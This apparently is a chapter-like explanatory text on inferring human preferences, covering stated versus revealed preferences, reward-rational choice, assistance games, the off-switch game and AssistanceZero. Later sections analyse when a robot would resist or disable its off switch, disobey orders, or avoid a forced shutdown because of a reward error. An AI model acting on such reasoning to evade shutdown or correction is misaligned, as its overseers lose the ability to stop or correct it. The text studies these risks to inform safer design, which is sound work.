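Ellis and Huang conclude that people had difficulty putting their preferences into words. Their main evidence comes from a prompt that Claude wrote for each person, using the same choices and instructions that the person had. An agent given this prompt did about as well as one given the choices. A written description can therefore contain nearly all the useful information, but people's own descriptions often didn't.

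Claude's prompts were also longer, averaging 1,546 characters compared with 239 for people's own. Some subjects may have been able to explain themselves but unwilling to write that much. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the main results were similar, but GPT predicted only 71% of choices from the prompts it wrote, no better than from people's own. It predicted 74% from Claude's prompts.

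The gap between the two agents was larger for people whose choices broke a basic rule of expected utility theory, the standard theory of risk. Under this theory, a lottery is worth the value of its prize to the person multiplied by the probability of winning. Someone who prefers a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40 should therefore also prefer a 25% chance of $30 to a 20% chance of $40, because both options are worth a quarter as much as before. Many people instead switch to the $40. Such reversals are called Allais-type choices, after the economist Maurice Allais, who wrote about them in 1953.

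Each subject had four opportunities to make a reversal of this general kind in the first set of questions. A quarter made none, and for them the two agents did about equally well. Each additional reversal was associated with a drop of about 4 percentage points in the prompt agent's accuracy, but only 2.6 points in the choice agent's. Ellis and Huang suggest that this is because people who follow expected utility theory only have to describe how they value money, while others also have to describe how they treat probabilities. Carelessness could produce a similar pattern, since people who answer at random also reverse themselves and probably write poor prompts.

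The choice agent did better for 46% of subjects, the prompt agent did better for 28%, and the two tied for 27%. With 13 questions, a single lucky guess changes a person's match rate by almost 8 points, so these results don't establish that 28% of people are better at explaining their preferences than showing them.

Subjects also had to choose one of the two agents to act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the agent that did better, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance. Most people picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were inaccurate. Those who relied on their prompt believed on average that it was the better guide, although it was the worse one. Luck decided some of the results, so nobody could have picked the better agent every time. Still, a studio couldn't safely assume that players know whether the companion should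 follow their log or their instructions.

#### Naming the wrong thing, or measuring it

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues ran a smaller study, *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), in which they gave 50 people pairs of imaginary emails and asked which one they would rather have an AI draft. The emails varied in urgency, the effort of writing them, the importance of the sender and whether they were routine. Effort had the strongest effect on the 750 choices and urgency on its own had almost none, but urgency came first when people ranked the four factors afterwards.

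Lai and colleagues overstate this by calling it a complete inversion, since the average ranks of urgency and effort were nearly equal (2.06 and 2.18). But people's rankings still didn't help predict their choices. A rule that weighted the factors by those rankings predicted 57.7% of choices, compared with 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights based on behaviour.

Results like this could mean that people don't know what they want, or that researchers measure something different from what people mean. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tested the second possibility with the PRISM dataset, whose participants rated the importance of qualities such as factuality and creativity before talking to the chatbots. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 answers.

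The researchers first measured each quality by a simple feature of the text, such as the number of numerals and capitalised words for factuality. On average across the qualities, people's stated priorities had no clear relation to how much they rewarded these features. The researchers then measured each quality by how other participants had judged the model that wrote the answer. With this measure, people who said they cared more about a quality gave relatively higher ratings to models that others found strong in it, although the effect was only about one point on a 100-point scale.

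Concrete requests also helped predict ratings. People generally rated longer answers higher, but this effect was weaker among those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations. Their priorities among the abstract qualities didn't predict this difference. Similarly, a player who says "take me the quick way" probably tells the companion more about which path to take at the next fork than one who says that efficiency matters to them.

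### Choices that people don't endorse

The lottery experiment treats a person's next choice as the right answer. Suppose someone gambles in both sets of questions, regrets it each time, and writes a prompt asking the agent to play safe. The choice agent scores well by gambling for them, while the prompt agent loses points for following their instructions. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that people's true preferences may be unclear, for example when immediate rewards lead them to act differently from what they say they want.

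Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, gave young adults one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and react to them instinctively. The participants then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much they wanted similar posts in their ideal feed. Half the posts in each set were low-quality, meaning they came from untrustworthy, conspiratorial or extremely partisan sources. Participants gave significantly more coins to the high-quality posts, but they didn't react to them more often than to the low-quality ones.

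The researchers then interviewed 20 of these people, aged 19 to 24. Each chose one of three invented characters and built a news feed for that character from 15 posts. The interviewees put trustworthy sources near the top. Random feeds were closer than theirs to a ranking of the same posts by engagement. As in the audit of Twitter's timeline, people's considered choices differed from a ranking by engagement.

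When asked why feeds contain so much content that users don't endorse, participants said that controversy attracts reactions and that platforms profit from attention. They also suggested that the most opinionated users react most, so the algorithm gives their tastes too much weight. One participant liked a single conspiracy post and then received many similar ones.

These explanations help show how a few reactions can fill a feed, but most can't account for the reactions in the survey, where the researchers had picked the posts. Haste is a more likely cause there. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, Kim and colleagues distinguish impulsive from reflective choices. Their one-minute scroll encouraged impulsive choices, whereas people had time to reflect when they used the coins.

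The study can't show how common a gap between choices and stated preferences is, because the researchers excluded the four people who didn't have one. Qualifying was also easy, because someone could react to one low-quality post and then give that kind of content no more than one coin. The coins might reflect what people think they ought to read. Inventing a character reduces the pressure to allocate them that way, but the feed then shows what participants think somebody else should see.

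Four of the 20 interviewees built feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, because they imagined themselves working for the platform. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources were reliable. A system that followed those two interviewees' stated aim could have served them better than one that copied their selections.

The lottery study and the news study therefore support opposite advice partly because they measure success differently. If the news study had aimed to predict the next reaction, a system trained on reactions might well have performed best. Someone has to judge whether a reaction or a coin better represents what the person wants, because neither experiment can show which does.

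### Combining choices with statements

An AI system can combine different kinds of evidence about what a person wants. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows how to do this in a single calculation, by treating everything the person does or says as a choice from a set of options. The programmer has to specify what else the person could have done and which robot behaviour each option stands for.

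| What the person does | What they could have done instead | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two clips | Picked the other | The behaviour in that clip |
| Demonstrates a route | Taken any other route | That route |
| Switches the robot off | Left it running | The robot stopping where it is |
| Says "Avoid the rug" | Given another instruction | Any route that avoids the rug |

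The Boltzmann formula then gives the probability of each choice:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × expected reward of what the choice stands for)

Considering what else a person could have said helps in interpreting their instructions. A robot told not to go into the water could obey by standing still, but a person who wanted that would probably have said so, which makes that reading unlikely. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies the same approach to six kinds of feedback, including ratings, corrections and descriptions.

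To combine several signals, the system multiplies their probabilities under each possible reward function. Take the player who has walked along the cliffs twice. When the companion allowed for the possibility that the player hadn't noticed the tunnel, "wants speed" had a probability of 0.57 and "wants scenery" 0.43. The player now says, "I prefer the quick way." Suppose that someone who wants speed would say this with probability 0.8, and someone who wants scenery with probability 0.2. The probability of "wants speed" becomes

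(0.57 × 0.8) / (0.57 × 0.8 + 0.43 × 0.2) = 0.84

Most of this probability, 0.83, is on the hypothesis that the player wants speed but doesn't know about the tunnel. The player's statement and walks seem to conflict, but ignorance of the tunnel explains both. A companion whose hypotheses didn't include ignorance of the tunnel would have started with a probability of 0.98 that the player wants scenery. After the same statement, it would still put that probability at 0.93 and treat the player's words as a mistake.

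The result also depends on how reliable the programmer assumes such statements to be:

| Says it if they want speed | Says it if they want scenery | "Wants speed" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.66 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.84 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.96 |

Only the ratio of the first two columns matters. In the second row, people who want speed usually say so, but people who want scenery say they want speed almost as often, perhaps because it sounds sensible, so the statement has little effect.

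In the 0.8 and 0.2 case, the statement multiplies the odds by 4. A walk by a player who knows both routes changes them by a factor of 7.4, so the programmer assumes that one walk is stronger evidence than one sentence. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* recommends estimating β from real data for each kind of feedback instead of assuming a value. In that 2022 study, overestimating people's rationality could seriously harm what the system learned, and fitting β helped even when people had systematic biases.

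Language models also have to weigh choices against stated preferences, though nobody gives them an explicit β. Ellis and Huang gave agents both a person's choices and that person's prompt. When the two conflicted, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. The researchers suggest that the companies' different training methods may explain the difference, but they didn't test this.

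A system can also use the formula to decide which kind of feedback to ask for. Jeon and colleagues found that, in simulated grids, demonstrations were more useful at first, and comparisons were more useful once the system had a rough estimate of what the person wanted. This supports the order that researchers had already used in Atari games.

The kind of feedback a person chooses can also be informative. If someone switches a robot off when they could have corrected its path, they may be signalling that every available correction was bad. In one simulated case, all the corrections led through lava, and a robot that took the choice of feedback into account learned more about the danger. But when the simulated person picked the kind of feedback at random, treating the choice as informative made the robot's inferences worse.

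Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the signals are independent once we know what the person wants, and they often aren't. The lottery subjects could look at their earlier choices while writing their prompts, so a prompt might partly summarise those choices, and Claude's prompts were based entirely on the choices. A system that treated such a prompt as new evidence would count the same choices twice.

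Impulsive reactions cause a similar problem. Suppose a user says they don't want angry posts, which divides the odds that they do by 4. If each tap on an angry post multiplies those odds by only 1.1, 15 taps cancel the statement. Lowering β for taps would only increase the number needed. If all the taps come from the same impulse, the system needs a separate hypothesis that the user reacts to posts they don't want, much as the companion needed one for a player who hadn't noticed the tunnel.

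## Acting on a preference that is still uncertain

After two walks along the cliffs and one remark from the player, the companion put the probability that the player wants speed at 0.84. It could act on this guess, as most of the methods so far do, or plan for the worst case, like the cautious robot in inverse reward design, which had nobody to ask. Because the player is still in the game, the companion can also find out more before it commits to a plan.

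Suppose the right route is worth 1 to the player and the wrong one 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.05 because it interrupts the game. Leading the player straight into the tunnel is worth 0.84 on average, while asking first is worth 0.95 if the player answers truthfully. If the companion were 97% sure that the tunnel was the right route, leading the player there without asking would be better. An *assistance game* applies this kind of calculation to everything an assistant does.

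### A reward that only the player knows

In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same world and share one reward function. The formal definition has six parts:

- the situations that can occur, and a rule for what happens next when both have acted
- the actions open to the person and those open to the assistant
- a set of reward parameters, written θ, each standing for something the person might want
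- a reward R that depends on the situation, both actions and θ
- the probability of each starting situation and each θ
- a discount γ for later rewards

The game begins with a random draw of θ, which only the person sees. At each step both act, see what the other did and earn the same reward. The assistant can use everything that has happened so far, but it sees neither θ nor the rewards, which would give θ away. The best pair of policies maximises the expected value of

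R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the reward at the first step, R₂ the reward at the second, and so on.

Fern and colleagues (2014) studied how an assistant should act when it is uncertain what a person wants, but they treated the person as part of the environment. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the person as a second player, who gains by teaching the assistant. Both players are rewarded according to the person's preferences. For example, a robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning should learn to bring the owner coffee, not to get coffee for itself.

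"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which a person benefits from teaching a robot her preferences. She makes two items by hand, choosing between paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose her θ is 0.52, and the robot starts with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1. A robot using ordinary IRL would then conclude that θ is above 0.5, averaging 0.75, and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her own items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot's are worth 3.2 more.

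Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting as if the robot weren't there is in general not the best policy for the person. This makes game logs harder to interpret, because a player who knows the companion is watching may stop at a viewpoint only to show it what they like. A companion that treats the stop as ordinary play will overestimate how much the player likes views.

### The off-switch game

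An assistant that is unsure of its goal also has a reason to let people stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study this with a single decision. A robot has an action in mind, which is worth U to a person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. Being off is worth 0. The robot's incentive to wait is

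expected value of (U × probability that the person allows the action) − max(expected U, 0)

The second term is what the robot could get without consulting anyone.

Suppose the companion is about to lead the player into the tunnel. This is worth 4 to a player who wants speed and −6 to one who wants scenery, and the companion assigns a 70% probability to the player wanting speed. Going ahead is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1. If the companion waits and the player decides correctly, the player stops it only if they want scenery, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.8. The incentive to wait is therefore 2.8 − 1 = 1.8.

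The incentive shrinks if the companion is more confident or if the player sometimes makes the wrong decision:

| Probability of "wants speed" | Go ahead | Wait, player never errs | Wait, player errs 10% of the time | Waiting is better if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 39% |
| 0.95 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 7% |
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 | never better |

A game companion that is certain what the player wants has nothing to learn from them, so any chance that the player is mistaken is a reason to ignore them. Ignoring a person is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

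Waiting helps only because the player's decision depends on what the player wants. If a power cut stopped the companion half the time regardless of what the player wanted, waiting would be worth 0.5 in the first row, which is less than going ahead.

The original analysis of imperfect people assumes that the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve and that people make Boltzmann-type errors, which become rarer as more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic and works out what the robot will do for any beliefs and any pattern of errors. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) let the person send the robot a message about their preferences and consider several kinds of limited rationality. They again find that a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is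 uncertain about what the person wants. But uncertainty isn't enough by itself. In the second row of the table, the companion is uncertain but still goes ahead if the player errs 10% of the time.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated robots that gave too little weight to what they had observed about a customer. These robots had a stronger incentive to wait but produced less value, and the loss was greater when they had more actions to choose from. A companion with the same flaw would ask the player at every fork, no matter how many times the player had already answered.

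The model also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. If the robot could learn about U in some other way, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

### Building a house that only the player can see

The examples so far have very few possible goals. Planning under uncertainty becomes extremely slow as goals and actions multiply, and earlier experiments with assistance games used fewer than 20 goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, used a version of Minecraft, a game in which players build things out of blocks. The player sees a transparent blueprint of a house, and the assistant has to help build the house without seeing the blueprint. Each place in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid can hold one of ten types of block, counting air, which allows more than 10^400 possible goals.

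At each step, either of them can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. The reward is the number of place and break actions still needed before the step, minus the number needed after it. A correct block therefore earns +1 and an incorrect one −1. (The paper prints this formula with the sign reversed, but its text gives the values correctly.)

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that makes actions more likely when they lead to more reward than expected. They trained and tested the assistant with a simulated player. The assistant built 0.0% of the house, and the player needed 203 place and break actions with the assistant, compared with 200 alone.

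At the start of training, an assistant can't predict what the house should look like, so most of the blocks it places are wrong. If a block has a one in four chance of being right, placing it earns −0.5 on average, while doing nothing earns 0. The shared reward also depends on the player's own successes and mistakes, which the assistant hardly affects, so the effect of a good block is hard to detect. The easiest thing for the assistant to learn is to stop building, and it then never discovers when building would help.

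Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, and adding a training signal for choosing the right type of block, raised the share of the house it built to 7.2%. But an assistant rewarded only for its own blocks no longer shares the player's reward, and Laidlaw and colleagues point out that it could gain by stopping the player from placing blocks so that it could place them itself.

#### Four predictions and a search

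AssistanceZero separates the problem of guessing the house from the problem of deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess at a superhuman level by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero can work out the result of a move from the rules of the game. In the building task, the next situation depends on what the player does, and the reward depends on a blueprint that the assistant can't see. AssistanceZero therefore uses a neural network that reads the history of the game and makes four predictions:

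- which assistant actions are worth considering
- how much reward is still to come
- the probability of each type of block at each place in the finished house
- what the player will do next

The assistant uses these predictions in a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many possible continuations of the game:

1. Choose an assistant action, favouring those that did well in earlier simulations and promising ones that the search has rarely tried.
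2. Draw an action for the player from the network's prediction.
3. Work out the new situation and estimate the reward, averaging over the houses the network considers possible.
4. Continue until the simulation reaches a new point in the tree, then add the network's estimate of the reward still to come.
5. Use the total to update the value of every action along the way.

During training, the assistant runs 100 simulations before each move and favours the action it has tried most often. Uncertainty affects its behaviour in the third step. If the network gives an 80% chance that a wooden block belongs in some place, putting one there has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. At 40%, the expected value is −0.2, so the assistant does better working elsewhere until the player's actions reveal more.

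The training program has the blueprint, which the assistant lacks, so it can correct the network's guesses about the house directly instead of relying on one noisy reward to train it. With the same simulated player as before, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and reduced the player's actions from 200 to 158. It did equally well when the researchers turned off the search after training, so its advantage over PPO didn't come from extra computation during play. In a separate test, an assistant without a memory of earlier steps contributed nothing, presumably because it is harder to infer the house from a single view of a half-built wall than from the order in which the player built it.

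### Simulating the player

AssistanceZero trained on about 8 million steps of play, far more than volunteers could supply, so it needed a simulated player. The choice of simulated player determines what the assistant learns to infer from each action. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated players. They had recorded 18 building sessions by five people, who built alone in half of the sessions and had an experienced Minecraft player as a helper in the other half.

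Two of the simulated players learned to maximise reward, one with PPO and some added randomness, the other with AlphaZero. Three were behaviour clones trained on different parts of the recordings. The last three used *piKL*, which runs a tree search for actions that bring the house closer to completion. The search starts from a behaviour clone's probabilities, so it tends to choose actions that a person might take. A setting controls how closely it follows the clone.

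Four of the eight are enough to show the pattern. The prediction error, measured on people building alone, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the person's real action. An error of 1.9 corresponds to a typical probability of about 15%, and an error of 12.2 to about 1 in 200,000.

| Player | Prediction error | House finished after 5 minutes | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
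| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Clone, all recordings | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, all recordings | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The players that maximise reward finish houses much faster than people do and predict people's actions very badly. The clone predicts well but builds too slowly, which Laidlaw and colleagues attribute to compounding errors. piKL predicts almost as well as the clone and builds at about the same speed as people. This match in speed is less impressive because the researchers chose piKL's setting partly to produce it. With a looser setting piKL built faster than people, and with a stricter one it built more slowly.

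The researchers then tested each assistant with all eight simulated players. Assistants trained with piKL players did best overall, and those trained with PPO and AlphaZero players did worst. Training with a perfectly efficient builder gives an assistant no examples of hesitation, wandering off or mistakes such as a misplaced window.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, examined the same difficulty in a game based on Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. An AI partner trained without human data may learn to rely on habits that people neither share nor understand. Laidlaw and colleagues cite the study as earlier evidence that models based only on reward predict people poorly, and that an assistant can do badly with real people if it misunderstands their strategies.

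### Results with simulated and real players

The main comparison was with two assistants that learned by imitation. One works like the autocomplete in a programming tool. It learned from 10,000 games played by the clone, with the blueprint removed, and acts when it is confident about what the player would do next. The other started from this assistant and then trained on the recordings of the experienced helper, much as InstructGPT first trained on answers written by contractors. All three then worked with the piKL player:

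| Assistant | Player's actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 240 | 2.3% |
| Trained on expert demonstrations | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

This test favours AssistanceZero, which had trained with the same simulated player. The researchers therefore recruited 16 people, each of whom built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with the assistant trained on demonstrations, and with a human expert, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the demonstration-trained assistant's at 1.7 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

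AssistanceZero's responses to corrections impressed participants. In one case it had built the walls too high. When the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the others, though nobody had programmed it to. Breaking a block is strong evidence that it doesn't belong in the house, and in most houses the walls have a level top.

The assistant learned what most houses look like by training on a curated collection. Participants in an earlier study, CraftAssist, had built any house they liked, and Laidlaw and colleagues used the results as blueprints, shrinking some of the larger ones to fit. The test blueprints were new to the assistant but came from the same collection. It therefore used curated data to interpret the player's behaviour. Such an assistant would treat a row of blocks as the likely start of a wall, and if the player were building a maze, it might keep adding roofs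 that the player had to remove.

Each participant also had an exact and unchanging goal, as in the jump-pad experiment, whereas few people who play Minecraft for fun have a blueprint. The assistant could only move, place and break blocks, so it couldn't ask questions. The experiment supports the claim that such assistants learn from watching and from correction, but it doesn't test whether they would ask useful questions.

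The study also doesn't show that assistance games work better than RLHF, because it didn't test full RLHF. One competing assistant went through the equivalent of the first stage, learning from demonstrations, and it had only nine sessions with an expert helper to learn from. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that annotators would have had to compare single actions, more than half of which are usually movements, and it is hard to judge whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up. Annotators could have compared longer clips instead, as they did for the Atari agents, but this would have differed from the procedure commonly used for chat assistants.

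For chat assistants, Laidlaw and colleagues propose collecting a large set of written tasks and having one language model play a user who wants one of them done. A second model, which knows the task, would judge the finished conversation. The assistant would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user into thinking the task was complete, because the judge would still give it a low score. The assistant would also have a reason to ask what the user meant. But somebody would have to choose the tasks, and the simulated user would have to behave enough like real users.

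### When the assistant is wrong about the person

The argument for accepting correction assumes that the assistant has a reasonable model of what people might want. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens when it doesn't. The paper considers a person whose orders to a robot are sometimes wrong. With a correct model, a robot that infers the person's preferences from the orders does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. The robot that infers preferences disobeys more often as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person.

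A robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about can disobey for the wrong reason. Suppose the companion knows only the length and view of three paths. The short path has a poor view, the medium one a fair view and the long one a fine view. If both features increase by equal steps from one path to the next, no combination of weights makes the medium path the single best choice. Whenever the player orders the companion to take that path because a friend's grave lies beside it, the companion treats the order as a mistake.

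In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models of human preferences lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more and still did better in the long run than a robot that always obeyed. Giving an assistant too many possible reasons for an order is therefore safer than giving it too few. The companion at the fork benefited in the same way from the hypothesis that the player doesn't know about the tunnel.

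Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for the robot to test its model of what people want. The robot obeys its first ten orders whatever it infers, and checks whether any preferences it can represent would make each order the best choice. If many orders fail this check, the model is probably missing something, so the robot goes on obeying. In the simulations, the test helped robots whose models lacked features and did no harm when the model was complete.

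A robot that is uncertain about what a person wants can still ignore an order to shut down if its reward function contains an error. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows which, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, and the robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. The robot is still uncertain about θ, but it rates the risky action higher for both values, so no order can change its decision, including an order to shut down.

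In 5% of cases, the formula is faulty and θ = 1. The person loses 50 in each of these cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. The robot can never earn more than 2, so the person would be better off without it. If the programmers instead force the robot to shut down when told to, the person can order the safe action first and shut the robot down if it disobeys. The person then gets 1 from a sound robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.

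A faulty robot may find a way to avoid the situations in which a forced shutdown switch works. Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't reliably prevent this. If the reward is large, robots that work properly will shut themselves down too. If it only makes up for what the robot expects to lose by shutting down, the robot will still avoid the switch whenever that brings even a slight advantage.

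Carey chose the numbers to illustrate the point, so they don't indicate how common such faults are. But the proofs about the off switch assume that the robot's beliefs about the reward are correct, and a shutdown button exists mainly for cases in which such a fault has occurred. Designers can combine an assistant that is uncertain about the reward with a separate switch. The assistant will accept many corrections without being forced, and the switch can stop it when the actual fault is one it hasn't allowed for.

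#### When people don't act as the theory assumes

Even an assistant with the right list of goals can misread what a person does. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve assistance games that no longer assumes the person is rational. The assistant can then plan around people's mistakes, but only if somebody can describe those mistakes.

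The assistant also has to decide whether the person is trying to teach it. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, the person first. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top.

Suppose the robot starts with a 20% probability on the wide shape, and the person, who does want it, puts a block at the side. A robot that uses ordinary IRL assumes the person is simply building. Someone who wanted the wide shape would certainly start at the side, and someone who wanted the tall one would do so half the time, so the probability of the wide shape becomes

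0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33

The robot still expects the tall shape and puts its block on top. The person wouldn't have done better by starting on top, since only the tall shape needs a block there. Whenever the robot's initial probability is below one third, the person cannot get the wide shape, and assuming they are more rational doesn't change this.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot assumes that the person is choosing blocks partly to inform it. Somebody who wanted the tall shape could have shown this clearly by putting a block on top, so when the person puts a block at the side, the robot infers that they want the wide shape and completes it. The method finds the best solution in a single round of reasoning, but only in games where every goal has an action that signals it clearly without the person giving anything up. The paperclip example doesn't meet this condition, because the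 woman had to give up a little to make her preference clear.

They tested the method by calculation, not with people, who may not send the signals it expects. Suppose 80% of people want the tall shape, the rest want the wide one, and nobody thinks about what the robot will infer. The IRL robot always builds the tall shape, so it satisfies 80% of people. Half of those who want the tall shape happen to start at the side, and the new robot gets their preference wrong. It satisfies the other half and everyone who wants the wide shape, which is 60% of people in all. It does better than the IRL robot only if more than half of the people who want the tall shape deliberately start on top.

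Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot leaves people more control even if its model of them is inaccurate. Someone who gets the wrong shape can learn to start with the other block next time. The IRL robot won't build the wide shape whichever block a person starts with, so someone who wants that shape can't learn how to get it.
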